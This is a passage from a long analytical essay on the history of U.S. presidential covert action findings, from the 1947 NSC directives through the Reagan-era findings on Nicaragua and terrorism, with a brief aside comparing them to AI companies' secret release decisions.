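# Written covert action findings as a record of secret justifications, and what they suggest for AI companies

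## What a covert action finding is and what a record made in advance can do

A covert action finding is a signed determination in which the U.S. President authorizes a secret operation abroad. It must state that the operation is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. Without a finding, no agency may fund the operation or carry it out. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* sets these terms today, and Congress has required findings for CIA operations since 1974.

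At first, though, the law did not require findings to be written. The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974 required the President to "find" that each CIA operation was important to national security, and Congress had to be told about the operation, but the finding could be oral. The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 did not change that. In January 1985, President Reagan required his own officials to put findings in writing, through a secret directive, the White House's *Covert Action Policy Approval and Coordination Procedures* (1985). Congress did not make this a statutory requirement until 1991.

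Presidents signed findings before 1985, which may be why sources so often misdate the requirement that findings be written. Daugherty's *Executive Secrets*, a book with a detailed account of the approval procedure, puts the written requirement in 1974. *Covert Action* (Cumming 2006), a background paper for Congress, gets the 1991 statute right but attributes the presidential order to a 1987 directive and omits the 1985 one. As Cumming notes, a President can revise or revoke such a directive without asking Congress, so until 1991 the written requirement lasted only as long as the President wanted it to.

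### Covert action, espionage and open force

Covert action is US government activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while the US role stays unacknowledged. Espionage is meant to gather information. Paying a foreign colonel for the plans of an air base is espionage, but paying the same colonel to join a coup is covert action and requires a finding.

The Congressional Research Service briefing *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) lists past covert actions, including the 1953 coup in Iran, the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba in 1961, the secret war in Laos, and support for the Solidarity union in Poland and the mujahidin in Afghanistan. People in these places could see that something was going on, but who was behind it was kept secret. The Defense Department uses a separate word, "clandestine", for activity that officials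 try to keep from being noticed at all, and clandestine activity needs no finding.

Covert action also has to be distinguished from open military action. The statute exempts "traditional" military activities and routine support for them, which in practice means work under a military commander, connected with hostilities in which the United States acknowledges its part or intends to. The exemption can be hard to apply. Under a 1991 Senate committee report, hiding weapons before an operation that the government would later acknowledge was routine support, but recruiting foreigners to help with the same operation went beyond that and could count as covert action. The House intelligence committee later complained that the Pentagon was labelling secret intelligence work as preparation for battle when the battle was remote and theoretical. The label matters because an operation classed as military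 needs no finding.

### Who drafts, reviews, signs and receives a finding

The request normally starts at the White House. In the Clinton years, according to Daugherty, only the President or the national security advisor could instruct the CIA to plan a covert action. The CIA division that would run the operation worked out options with its own lawyer and drafted the finding. A group within the operations directorate reviewed the draft, and then an agency-wide group reviewed it with the general counsel and the comptroller taking part. The draft then went back to the White House, where an interagency working group, a committee of departmental deputies, and a committee of their bosses each reviewed it in turn before the President signed it.

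Much of this rested on the White House's *Approval and Review of Covert Action* (1993), a directive issued on the last full day of George H. W. Bush's presidency. Under it, the CIA prepared all findings, and members of the National Security Council (NSC), the President's senior foreign policy and defence advisers, normally received the papers four days before they met. The CIA's internal regulation on the subject, *Covert Action* (2017), still listed the directive as an authority. Daugherty thinks the layers of review have made "rogue" CIA operations impossible. That may be true of operations that go through review, but by his own account the people running the Iran arms sales of the mid-1980s deliberately bypassed it.

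Daugherty reports that a finding rarely exceeds two pages. It opens with a statement that the President finds the program to be in the national interest. It also names the foreign policy objective, assigns the operation to the CIA, gives the country or issue covered, and describes the methods in very general terms. A supporting document gives the details in sections on policy objectives, the plan of action, the risks and the resources required.

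Few people read a finding. The 1985 directive allowed two copies of an approved finding, the original with the NSC staff and one with the agency doing the work. Congress got a briefing based on an unsigned, undated summary, and no other paper. In October 1987, a new White House directive gave Congress a copy of the signed finding. Today the President must report a finding in writing, normally before the operation begins, to the Senate and House select committees that oversee US intelligence. If he decides that extraordinary circumstances make it essential to limit access, he may report it only to the "Gang of Eight", which consists of the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and ranking minority member of each intelligence committee.

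The law requires the President to inform these people of the finding, but he does not need their approval. Congress can still refuse to fund an operation, and members can object in private. People disagree about whether the eight leaders can do much with the information. In a companion paper on notification, the Congressional Research Service reports critics' complaint that members who receive restricted briefings cannot take notes, consult their own lawyers or talk to committee colleagues. Defenders answer that the leaders can take a concern straight to the President, and that briefing only a few people protects operations still under way.

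A Memorandum of Notification changes or extends an existing finding once an operation is running. It also needs the President's approval, and people often loosely call it a finding. A new method, a much larger budget, a sharp rise in risk or the cancellation of the program requires a memorandum, while a wholly new operation requires a new finding. The State Department historians' *Note on U.S. Covert Actions*, in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, describes how the Carter administration first used these memoranda to add riskier, costlier or more local operations to broad "worldwide" findings.

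The limits on how far a memorandum can extend a finding have varied. The 1985 directive did not allow a memorandum to change an operation's objectives or to add targets or countries. By 1993 a memorandum could cover a change in the countries involved, so long as the action still served the objectives in the original finding. The justification for an expanded operation can therefore come from a finding that a President signed with a smaller operation in mind. As a partial safeguard against drift, the 1993 directive made a finding lapse after its annual review unless the President renewed it in writing.

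### When the facts behind a decision are secret

Officials give public reasons for most government decisions. A minister who closes a hospital has to explain why at the time, and a year later anyone can compare the explanation with what happened. With covert action, the first public explanation often comes after a leak or a failure, when officials already know how things turned out. Outsiders cannot check that explanation against the facts, which are secret, or against earlier public statements, because officials made none. In a third paper in its series, the Congressional Research Service says this secrecy is why overseeing intelligence differs from overseeing more open parts of government. A company that develops AI is in a somewhat similar position when it releases a model, or holds one back, based on test results and security details that it will not publish.

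The worry is later rationalization: justifying a decision afterwards by reasons that did not produce it. This need not involve lying. An official may sincerely come to believe that the reason which looks best now was the reason all along. The natural remedy is a contemporaneous record, meaning a record that officials make when they take the decision, before they know its results. Nobody can have tailored such a record to an outcome that had not happened yet. (The covert action rules use the phrase more narrowly, for the written note of an emergency oral approval, which officials must turn into a proper finding within 48 hours.)

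Even a finding written in advance can state a genuine foreign policy objective and leave out the reason that decided the matter. By Daugherty's account, the deputies' committee also considers domestic politics when it reviews a draft, including the President's standing in the polls, how soon the next election is, and pressure from Americans with ties to the country concerned. None of the headings he lists for the finding or its supporting document has an obvious place for these considerations.

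### Three claims about writing

Written reasons might constrain rationalization in three ways. Writing them down could change the decision itself, limit what officials can say afterwards, or help investigators establish what happened. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because any one could be true while the others are false.

The most ambitious of these claims is that writing changes the decision. It plausibly could, because an official who has to name the objective, the participants and the risks may discover that he can't, and a President may hesitate to sign the result. The 1987 and 1993 directives also asked officials, to the extent possible, to go ahead only if they were confident that the American public would find the operation sensible once it came out. Good evidence that writing has this effect would be a proposal that somebody dropped or cut down because of how it looked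 on paper.

Daugherty also describes Presidents retreating after objections from Congress. A letter from the House intelligence committee persuaded the Reagan White House to drop a program in Africa. Reagan also reportedly had to rescind a finding aimed at overthrowing Manuel Noriega, the ruler of Panama, after legislators feared that the plan might get Noriega killed. Reagan had apparently already signed that finding, so putting it in writing had not stopped him, and the legislators might have objected just as strongly to a spoken proposal. When George H. W. Bush later raised his own Noriega plan with the committees, apparently in a briefing, they found it too vague. Daugherty adds that it is unclear whether Presidents in such cases found the arguments convincing or simply did not want a fight with powerful members of Congress.

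A record can limit what officials say afterwards only if it is specific enough to contradict them. A finding that offers no reason beyond "important to the national security" is compatible with almost any explanation a President might give later. Someone also has to be able to point out the contradiction. A member of the Gang of Eight may know that the reason the President gives on television differs from the one in the finding, but not be free to say so in public. So a finding might keep officials consistent in closed committee meetings but have very little effect on their speeches.

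To help investigators, a finding needs only an authentic date, a signature, the names of the agencies involved and a surviving copy. The stated reasons don't have to be honest, since a dated finding with a false reason is still evidence of who approved what, and when. The number of copies and who holds them matter a good deal. The 1985 directive provided for two copies, so a finding could vanish if two offices lost it. Under the 1993 directive, every NSC member and Congress received a copy, which made it much harder to make a finding disappear.

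A record can help investigators even if it didn't change the decision. Suppose a President wants to bring down the government of a country called Verania because it seized his friends' mine. In February he tells his national security advisor to get $10 million to striking truck drivers there. Staff then draft a finding, which he signs on March 5. It gives the objective as stopping Verania from leasing a port to a hostile navy and names the CIA and one allied intelligence service as participants. The money moves on March 9. By August the strike has turned into riots, forty people are dead and a newspaper has the story. The President tells reporters that he acted to get food to a starving province.

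Investigators who obtain the finding learn that the President approved the operation four days before the payment, that the CIA was following orders, and that an ally was to take part. They also see that it doesn't mention food, which undermines his story about food. But writing the finding had no effect on what he did, because he had settled the target, the method and the sum in February. The finding also omits his actual motive, the mine. If the drafter had written "to promote stability in the region" instead of mentioning the port, the story about food would have fitted the finding, and investigators would have had only the date, the signature and the participants.

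Investigators who had only the finding could not tell this case from one in which lawyers had talked the President down from $50 million, because the signed pages might be identical. The difference would show up in earlier drafts, minutes and dissents. The 1985 directive provided for advisers' dissents to go to the President with the draft and for written minutes of their meetings. The 1993 directive let NSC members deliver dissents "orally or in writing". Under both directives, officials were to keep the number of files to the absolute minimum.

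## 1947 to 1979: from deniable orders to a decision the President must own

The CIA carried out covert action for 27 years before any law required the President to approve it, and for most of that time the officials around him had reasons to keep his role off paper. The agency's authority came from secret directives of the National Security Council. The first, NSC 4-A of December 1947, instructed the CIA's director to carry out covert psychological operations, and the agency used it to try to influence the Italian election of 1948. The directive set no procedure for approving individual operations. Six months later NSC 10/2 replaced it and extended the CIA's mandate to sabotage, economic warfare and help for guerrillas. As *Foreign Relations of the United States* records, NSC 10/2 also defined covert operations as ones planned so that the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility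 for them" if they were uncovered.

### Committees as circuit breakers

Much of the evidence about how approvals worked comes from the Church Committee, a Senate committee under Frank Church that investigated the intelligence agencies for 15 months from January 1975. Its *Final Report* (1976) drew on NSC records that Congress had never seen before. Its chapter *The President's Office* describes the approval system directive by directive.

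At first a small panel could review the CIA's proposals but had no power to approve them, and between 1949 and 1952 the director approved 81 projects on his own authority. In December 1955 a directive, NSC 5412/2, made representatives of the President and the Secretaries of State and Defense responsible for approval. This body, the Special Group, became the 303 Committee in 1964, after a book published its name. It became the 40 Committee in 1970, partly because the press had named the 303 Committee too.

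These committees did put reasons on paper. Before a meeting, members of the 40 Committee normally received a memorandum describing what the CIA expected to achieve, the cost, the alternatives, the risks, and what might follow if the operation became public. That is more reasoning than a finding usually contains, and close to what Daugherty describes in a finding's supporting document. According to a 1967 CIA memorandum, reviewers had amended some proposals and rejected others, sometimes because the State Department objected. The CIA had an interest in showing that outsiders supervised it, and the memorandum credits the reviewers' objections without mentioning any effect of having to write the proposals down. Still, it is some evidence that a government may change its plans when it has to submit them to people who can refuse.

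The President was often absent from the files. Richard Helms, a former CIA director, testified that the Special Group served as a "circuit-breaker so that these things did not explode in the President's face". Before 1969, the committee's approvals apparently did not routinely go to the President. A proposal formally went to him if the members disagreed about it, or if one of them thought it important or sensitive enough to need him.

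Officials later disagreed about what this meant in practice. Bromley Smith, who served on the NSC staff from 1958 to 1969, told investigators that the government could do certain things "that the President was not advised of". Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, told a House committee that the President had personally approved every covert operation during Kissinger's time in Washington, and almost certainly in every earlier period. Both men had been close to the process, and there was no routine of presidential signatures to settle the matter.

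Plausible denial began as a way to hide United States involvement in covert operations. The Church Committee's *Covert Action as a Vehicle for Foreign Policy Implementation* explains that, by the time the Senate investigated, officials had extended it to hide the decisions of the President and his senior staff. Subordinates withheld details so that their superiors could truthfully deny knowing them. They also spoke in euphemisms, and a President could do the same when he wanted something done.

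This makes it very hard to work out later what anybody meant. If an aide says that the agency will "take care of" a foreign leader and the President nods, he may have approved a killing, approved a bribe, or missed the hint. An investigator could not tell which, even from an accurate note of the conversation.

### Approvals that nobody could trace

The Church Committee found that the 40 Committee and its predecessors had individually considered only about 14 percent of the several thousand covert projects undertaken since 1961. By a 1962 count, the Special Group had separately approved 86 of 550 projects. The CIA said in a 1972 manual that the committee looked at all major and critical projects and gave broader guidance for the rest. That is a reasonable way to run a large program if officials can tell in advance which projects are minor, but the CIA counted recruiting a foreign agent as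 low-risk work, and some of those agents proved important.

One agent, code-named QJ/WIN, was assigned to spot Europeans with "criminal and underworld connections". The CIA later considered using him in ZR/RIFLE, a project to maintain a standby assassination capability. A senior officer held ZR/RIFLE as a special assignment that the Special Group did not review, although the officer answered to a related group on other matters. Senate investigators asked whether CIA officers had thought they needed express approval for assassination plans, and whether anyone had sought or given it. The NSC had apparently never approved ZR/RIFLE or the use of agents like QJ/WIN, but several ranking CIA officials testified that such projects fell within the general policy approved at that level.

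Nobody could show that these officials were wrong. The governing policy of the period, NSC 5412/2, authorized sabotage, subversion and "all compatible activities necessary to accomplish the foregoing". In 1962 the CIA's general counsel advised that only the directive's own broad terms limited what the agency could do. Those terms were loose enough for an official to read an assassination project into them years afterwards. The directive's text is consistent with the officials having read it that way at the time, but they may also have arrived at that reading only when senators started asking questions, and the text is equally consistent with that.

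In another case the investigators did trace the order. In 1970 President Nixon instructed the CIA to promote a military coup in Chile and not to consult the 40 Committee. A gap in the committee's files therefore did not always conceal who was responsible, but it did mean the committee had no chance to act on an operation it didn't know about.

Even when proposals reached the committee, the review could be cursory. Under Nixon, couriers circulated the papers and members voted by telephone, meeting in person mainly for major new initiatives. The Church Committee judged the yearly reviews of continuing operations to be little more than a formality, and some operations lingered for 20 to 25 years.

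### The Hughes-Ryan Amendment, phrase by phrase

Congress changed the President's role in covert action with one long sentence in a foreign aid bill. The amendment, named after Senator Harold Hughes and Representative Leo Ryan, became law on December 30, 1974, as part of the *Foreign Assistance Act of 1974*.

Under the clause, "no funds" appropriated under any act could go to operations abroad "by or on behalf of the Central Intelligence Agency" until the President had met certain conditions. A covert operation without a finding thus became an unlawful use of public money, whatever its merits. The ban covered only the CIA, though another version of the clause, printed in the House record during the debate, would have extended it to "any other agency of the United States Government".

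The ban exempted activities "intended solely for obtaining necessary intelligence", so it did not apply to espionage. It did not define "operations". In *The Impact of the Iran-Contra Matter on Congressional Oversight of the CIA*, two CIA lawyers, Bruemmer and Silverberg, write that the agency concluded counterintelligence and some covert support for other departments needed no finding. The Justice Department agreed, reasoning that Congress could not have wanted the President involved in the CIA's day-to-day work. The argument is plausible, though it comes from the agency that benefited from it. A separate clause exempted operations during a declared war or under the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on sending forces into combat.

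The finding originated in a condition that barred the CIA from spending the money "unless and until the President finds that each such operation is important" to US national security. The words "and until" were a late addition. According to the Congressional Record's *Amendment Offered by Mr. John L. Burton* (1974), the House accepted them on December 11 without controversy. They made it explicit that the President had to decide before the CIA could spend the money.

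The phrase "important to the national security" met more opposition. Representative Elizabeth Holtzman wanted to replace it with "vital to the national defense". She called the existing phrase "so broad as to be almost meaningless" and argued that it would let a President authorize the subversion of a foreign government almost whenever he thought it desirable. Lucien Nedzi of Michigan replied that her wording might stop the CIA from working against drug traffickers or terrorists. Ryan defended his text mainly on the grounds that stronger wording could not win enough votes, calling it "as strong as we can get at this particular time". Members had a minute each near the end of the debate, and the House rejected Holtzman's amendment. Her description of the phrase was accurate, since it is hard to think of an operation that a President would want to run but could not honestly call important.

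The President also had to report "a description and scope" of the operation to Congress "in a timely fashion". Read strictly, the words "unless and until" apply to this report as well as to the finding, so no money could be spent until Congress had received it. But the Church Committee reported that the CIA's director did not feel obliged to inform the committees before an operation began, though he sometimes did. Under Carter, the agency usually notified Congress within 48 hours. The alternative version in the House record would have ruled out reporting afterwards, because it allowed spending "if but not before" the President had both made his finding and sent Congress a report.

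Sources disagree on whether the CIA had to tell six committees or eight, because the number grew. The statute names only the Senate Foreign Relations and House Foreign Affairs committees, and otherwise refers to "appropriate committees". The Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both houses already received CIA reports, so the total in 1974 was six, as the CIA's *Proposals on Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* confirms. It rose to eight after the Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in May 1976 and the House created its own in July 1977 (both dates are from the CIA's *Legislative Oversight of Intelligence*). Bruemmer and Silverberg give the figure as eight, as if it had applied from the start, and add that the eight committees involved more than 200 members and aides. The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 cut the number to two.

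The amendment allowed the finding to be oral. It required the President to conclude that the operation was important and to report what it was and how large it was, but not to explain why it was important, what else he had considered or what might go wrong.

### A signature that officials wanted to avoid

The administration first complained about who would find out. In December 1974, in *Signing Statement for the Foreign Aid Authorization Bill*, NSC staff member Richard Kennedy (1974) listed the duty to brief six committees among the bill's "major deficiencies". In the accompanying letter, CIA director William Colby warned about leaks. His secret testimony on Chile had already leaked, and he blamed a House rule that entitled every member to see committee records. Colby asked President Ford for a public statement about protecting the information but did not object to the finding itself.

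That objection came later, in June 1975, when a commission on the organization of foreign policy chaired by Robert Murphy proposed keeping the reports to Congress but dropping "the personal certification of the President". Ford recommended the same change to Congress in February 1976. Congress kept the requirement, and replaced it with a stricter one when it repealed Hughes-Ryan in 1991.

The requirement probably had some practical effect, or it would not have attracted this attention. Its opponents seem to have been bothered that it tied the President personally to each operation. The Church Committee agreed that it did so and welcomed the change, declaring that plausible denial, "at least as it applies to the President, is dead". Major new operations could no longer go ahead without his knowledge and approval.

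Ford's own executive order of February 1976 also moved responsibility to the President. It kept the idea of hiding the government's role, but it transferred the power of approval from the 40 Committee to the President alone. A new advisory group had to meet formally, which ended approval by telephone. It also had to prepare a recommendation, "including any dissents, for the President prior to his decision". The President would therefore see the arguments on both sides, but the order did not ask him to say which had persuaded him.

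### How much reasoning the early documents hold

The committee was right that the President could no longer be kept out of major operations, but it is less clear that he knew much about the small ones. Although the statute referred to "each such operation", some projects received no individual review. The CIA sent these to the President, and then to the congressional committees, in what the Church Committee called "omnibus form".

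Late in Ford's term and throughout Carter's, this grew into the practice of worldwide findings, which covered lower-risk operations in support of a broad policy goal. Separate papers called "Perspectives", which the CIA drafted and the State Department cleared, gave the specific instructions and spelled out the themes officers should stress. *Foreign Relations of the United States* notes that, at least initially, these papers did not have to go back to the President, who had already approved the broad goal.

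For large operations, the reasoning was mostly in meeting records. In 1975 the 40 Committee met nine times about Angola, where the United States was considering intervention in a civil war, and an interagency working group met 24 times between August 1975 and January 1976. The National Security Council met about it once, on June 27, and the minutes (National Security Council, 1975) show President Ford receiving a briefing and asking officials to prepare options. A historian asking why the United States acted in Angola would learn more from these records than from a presidential statement that the matter was important.

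But the meeting records also have gaps, some of them where the President's own reasons should be. When officials were planning covert action in Portugal in the summer of 1975, one of them, apparently Kissinger, complained about a draft strategy, saying "we want action, not philosophy" and that the President had been "bugging" him to do something. The State Department's *Portugal, 1973–1976* reports that no record was found of a discussion between Kissinger and Ford on August 8. Ford's wishes are recorded here only in an impatient subordinate's remark, which is similar to how things worked before 1974.

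### Carter rewrites the Iran finding

One Carter finding, dated December 27, 1979, survives with part of its drafting history. It is the best early evidence on whether a written text makes the signer think. Iranian militants had taken Americans hostage in Tehran eight weeks earlier. Ayatollah Khomeini's government had backed the militants, and the administration was considering contacts with his opponents in exile.

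On December 20 Carter's senior advisers met to decide what these contacts were for. According to the State Department's *Record of a Special Coordination Committee (Intelligence) Meeting*, Shapour Bakhtiar, the Shah's last prime minister, was asking whether he should join forces with a particular general and whether the Americans would help him get Saudi money through Egypt. The CIA director, Stansfield Turner, needed a finding before he could answer. The advisers agreed that the aim was "a broad, pro-Western front capable of forming an alternative government".

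Cyrus Vance, the Secretary of State, said this was a major step because the group had decided to unite people to bring down Khomeini. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, put it more gently, saying the proposed actions only "could" lead to another government. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security advisor, said the finding would also be useful if Khomeini fell on his own. They unanimously recommended that Carter sign it.

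The draft sent to Carter proposed propaganda and political and economic action "to support opposition to Khomeini's radical regime". Carter struck out the sentence and wrote his own above it. His version kept the same methods but stated the purpose as "to encourage the establishment of a responsible and democratic regime in Iran".

So Carter read the text and cared enough about its stated purpose to replace it, whereas in earlier years aides had tried to keep such papers away from the President. The original purpose, supporting Khomeini's opponents, would have covered help for a general who wanted a military dictatorship. Carter's wording at least gave officials a reason to ask what kind of government a general wanted.

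The record does not show that Carter's rewording changed the operation. He removed no methods, and there is no sign that his edit excluded any group or cut any budget, although a few lines of the record remain secret. The advisers met again on December 21, apparently with his new wording in front of them, and concluded that the finding, read together with the notes of their discussion, gave them the authority they needed. They also saw that someone could read "encourage the establishment of a responsible and democratic regime" as a plan to reform Khomeini's government, which would hardly justify contacts with people who wanted to overthrow it. They therefore agreed, and recorded, that the finding did not mean they expected his regime to change in that way.

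Carter may have made the edit partly or wholly for appearances. His advisers had noted that the finding might leak, and a sentence about democracy would look better in a newspaper than one about backing the opposition. We can't tell from the crossed-out draft whether he was thinking about this, about what he wanted to achieve in Iran, or both. Neither version mentions the hostages, explains why the United States needed a different government in Tehran, or weighs the chance of failure.

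Carter approved the notes as well as the finding, and the advisers expected his approval of the notes to matter when they dealt with the congressional committees. This tied him to the fuller account of the operation, including Vance's blunt description of it. The finding's operative sentence referred to a responsible and democratic Iran, and anyone who read only that sentence would have had to guess at the decision to bring down Khomeini.

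## 1980 to 1985: notice to eight leaders, and findings that did not match the operation in Nicaragua

In December 1979 Carter's advisers expected to discuss the finding on Iran with the congressional committees. Over the next four months Carter kept two other operations in Iran from Congress. In the first, the CIA rescued six Americans trapped there by the revolution. Stansfield Turner, the agency's director, later acknowledged to the House intelligence committee that Congress had not heard about it at first. The second was the failed mission to rescue the embassy hostages in April 1980. Turner briefed the intelligence committees only after it was over.

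Later that year Congress passed the Intelligence Oversight Act. Senators had introduced the bill on February 8, more than two months before the rescue attempt, as part of a long charter for the intelligence agencies, and it already required officials to tell the two intelligence committees about covert operations in advance. Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi (2019), in *The Barr/Cheney/Bush Turning Point for CIA Notifications to the Senate*, are therefore only partly right to call the act a direct response to the rescue attempt. The Carter administration at first opposed the requirement for advance notice and asked to keep the Hughes-Ryan standard of reporting "in a timely fashion", according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980* (1980).

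The idea of telling only a few people seems to have come partly from the rescue attempt. Most committee members reportedly understood why Carter had kept quiet, but Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, thought his silence showed distrust. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* quotes Bayh's suggestion that a President worried about leaks could inform a smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". On May 6, less than two weeks after the mission, the committee adopted Senator Daniel Inouye's clause naming eight leaders, now called the Gang of Eight. The committee set the rest of the charter aside. The oversight provisions became law in October as section 407 of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1981* (1980).

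### Three ways of telling Congress

Normally, agency heads had to keep both intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", including about "any significant anticipated intelligence activity", which covered every CIA covert operation. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence explained that its members should be told of an operation at the time of the finding.

The President could limit this notice to the eight leaders if he determined that "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" made the limit essential, but he still had to give notice in advance. Walter Huddleston, who managed the bill in the Senate, expected the eight to inform the full committees when they judged the time right, under procedures that the committees would write. More than thirty years later, the Congressional Research Service found no sign of such procedures in either committee's rules, and by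 then critics were saying that limited notice was overused.

The act also required a President who gave Congress no prior notice to "fully inform" the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion" and give "a statement of the reasons for not giving prior notice". He had to inform the full committees; telling only the eight leaders afterwards was not enough. The Senate committee wanted the reasons so that it could judge whether he had valid grounds and whether Congress needed to change the law.

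This was new, because Hughes-Ryan had not required a President to give reasons for anything. But he had to give reasons only for the delay, and he could write them after he knew how the operation had turned out, when rationalization is easiest. A President who limited notice to the eight leaders had to determine that doing so was essential, but the act did not require him to explain why or to put any of this in writing.

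None of these routes gave Congress a veto. The act stated that prior notice did not mean an operation needed the committees' approval to start, a proviso that Senator Howard Baker had pushed for. The committees' power over money worked slowly, because the CIA usually pays for a new operation from a contingency reserve that Congress has already funded. Legislators who dislike an operation can refuse to replenish the reserve the following year.

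Turner still thought consultation made a difference. He testified that the committees' reviews of covert action findings had "influenced the way in which we have carried them out", and that the influence was "absolutely" beneficial. William Colby, an earlier director, testified that advance discussion let officials find out what Congress would not tolerate before it repudiated them in public. Both men had an interest in good relations with the committees, but both had also run the agency under Hughes-Ryan. They credited the people who reviewed the findings and did not mention any effect of writing them.

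The duty to give advance notice applied only "to the extent consistent with" the constitutional powers of the President and Congress, and the two branches disagreed about what those powers were. Huddleston thought that only a lack of time could constitutionally excuse withholding notice. Colby's example was a cable that arrives in the middle of the night with an opportunity of vast importance and needs an answer in three hours. The administration argued that the President's powers might justify withholding notice in other cases too. The senators knew they had not settled the matter. The *Report to the Senate of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1981) quotes the majority leader, Robert Byrd, as saying that a President would enter a constitutional "buffer zone" "at his peril".

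The Senate passed the bill by 89 votes to 1. The one opponent, William Proxmire of Wisconsin, called the reporting requirement the bill's largest loophole and said that it "really ends any kind of effective reporting requirement". His objection had merit, because the act did not define "timely" and left the President to judge what the Constitution let him withhold. In the Nicaraguan case, however, the committees did receive notice, and the problem was what officials told them.

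The act also left in place the duty to make a finding. Section 407 removed Hughes-Ryan's reporting clause and its exemption for wartime operations, but kept the ban on spending "unless and until the President finds" an operation important to national security. Some summaries, including Cumming's, wrongly say that Congress repealed Hughes-Ryan in 1980. The Senate committee wrote in 1981 that the requirement "remains in the law". President Reagan's January 1986 finding on Iran, reprinted in the Los Angeles Times' *Text of Reagan ‘Finding’ That OKd Arms Sale* (1987), cites the amendment in its heading as section 662 of the Foreign Assistance Act. A bill in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1988* (1988) still proposed to repeal the amendment, and Congress did so in 1991. If Congress had repealed the whole amendment in 1980, no statute would have required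 Reagan to make a finding on Nicaragua.

### The stated purposes of the war in Nicaragua

Reagan signed that finding on December 1, 1981. His administration accused the Sandinistas, a left-wing movement that had taken power in Nicaragua in 1979, and their Cuban allies of arming guerrillas elsewhere in Central America, above all in El Salvador. The published text of Reagan's *Finding Pursuant to Section 662* (1981) is very short. It declares the operation important to national security and gives its scope as "Central America". The text under "Purpose" reads "Support and conduct [deleted] paramilitary operations against [deleted] Nicaragua".

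The unredacted words under "Purpose" describe only a method, which could have served either to stop trucks carrying rifles to El Salvador or to put a new government in Managua. The redacted words may have been more informative. The finding also directed the CIA's director to give the intelligence committees "such briefings as necessary", and Congress learned what the operation was for mostly from briefings. Officials presented it as a way to cut off the flow of arms to the Salvadoran guerrillas.

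In February 1982 the Washington Post reported that Reagan had approved a plan to counter the Cuban presence in Nicaragua. NZPA-Reuter's *C.I.A. ‘plans to stir up Nicaragua’* relayed the Post's report that the plan included getting friendly governments to disrupt the supply lines. By then the CIA was supporting the contras, Nicaraguan rebels fighting the Sandinistas. According to *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), the report of the congressional committees that later investigated the administration, Congress was soon debating the program, and officials responded that they did not intend to overthrow the Nicaraguan government.

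Critics could now compare the operation with its stated purpose. The administration denied that it was trying to overthrow the Nicaraguan government, but the CIA was arming the contras, who plainly wanted to do so. In December 1982 Congress held the administration to its denial by passing a law that barred the CIA and the Defense Department from giving military support to any irregular group "for the purpose of overthrowing the Government of Nicaragua" or of provoking fighting between Nicaragua and Honduras. This was the first Boland Amendment, named after Edward Boland, who chaired the House intelligence committee.

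The ban did not stop the war because it depended on the administration's purpose in arming the contras. The same rifles could be used to intercept arms shipments or to march on the capital, so the administration could say that its own aim was to stop the shipments, whatever the contras wanted. Nobody could disprove that from the weapons supplied. Members of Congress could have checked compliance if they had instead banned attacks on particular kinds of target or limited how many fighters the CIA could equip.

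They could still draw inferences from what the rebels attacked. On September 8, 1983, CIA-backed contras bombed the Managua airport while two senators, William Cohen and Gary Hart, were on a plane about to land there. Arms can pass through an airport, so even this attack could be reconciled with the official purpose, though the argument would be strained.

Both intelligence committees had already challenged the policy in May 1983, though *Iran-Contra Affair* notes that they did so differently. The House committee wanted to end the covert program. The Senate committee was willing to continue it, but wanted the administration to set out its objectives clearly in a new finding before it would approve more money. Reagan signed a new finding in September, which the Iran-Contra investigation later catalogued as *Exhibit GPS-2* (1983). It kept the aim of hampering the arms traffic and added the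 aims of making the Sandinistas stop supporting insurgencies, diverting their resources, and bringing them to negotiate with their neighbors. Overthrowing them was still not a stated aim.

The Senate committee got the clearer statement it had asked for, which brought the stated purpose closer to what the CIA was already doing. When the only stated purpose was to intercept weapons, a raid far from any smuggling route was hard to defend. Once the purposes included diverting Nicaragua's resources, almost any damage would qualify, because the Sandinistas would have to spend money repairing it. The new finding was probably more candid than the old one, but it made it harder to show that the CIA had gone beyond what the finding allowed.

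### The harbor mining

In late 1983 and early 1984 the CIA attacked Nicaragua's harbors and mined them. According to Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi, CIA officers led the attacks, although the finding had indicated that no Americans would be involved. They presumably mean the September 1983 finding, since the surviving words of the 1981 finding, "support and conduct", seem to let the CIA run operations itself.

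The CIA could defend the statement about the operation's purpose much more easily than the statement about its participants. An official could argue that mining a port diverted Nicaragua's resources or put pressure on the Sandinistas to negotiate. But the statement about participants was narrow and factual, so anyone who learned that American CIA officers had taken part could see that it was false.

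But people learned of the mining from the press and the damage to ships, not from the finding. On April 9, 1984, Nicaragua took the United States to the International Court of Justice, asking for an order that it "immediately cease and desist" from supporting the rebels (*Military and Paramilitary Activities*, 1984). Barry Goldwater, a Republican who now chaired the Senate intelligence committee and supported the program, wrote an angry letter to William Casey, Reagan's CIA director, complaining that he had not been told about the mining. The Senate condemned it in a nonbinding vote of 84 to 12.

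So the stated limits made the complaint more precise but did not prevent the operation. Goldwater still supported the contras, but he objected that the CIA had not told him how it was fighting the war. Before April, a member who suspected that the operation had gone beyond its stated purpose could raise the matter only in closed session and could not forbid anything. Officials could also amend the stated purpose. It took a public scandal for Congress to vote, later in 1984, to stop funding the contras.

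### A finding that declared its own actions lawful

On November 13, 1984, a week after winning re-election, Reagan signed a finding on terrorism. Car bombs and kidnappings in Lebanon had frustrated his officials, and some wanted to strike first, for example by blowing up a known terrorist hideout in Beirut. Such a strike could kill people, and an executive order Reagan had signed in December 1981 barred the intelligence agencies from any part in assassination.

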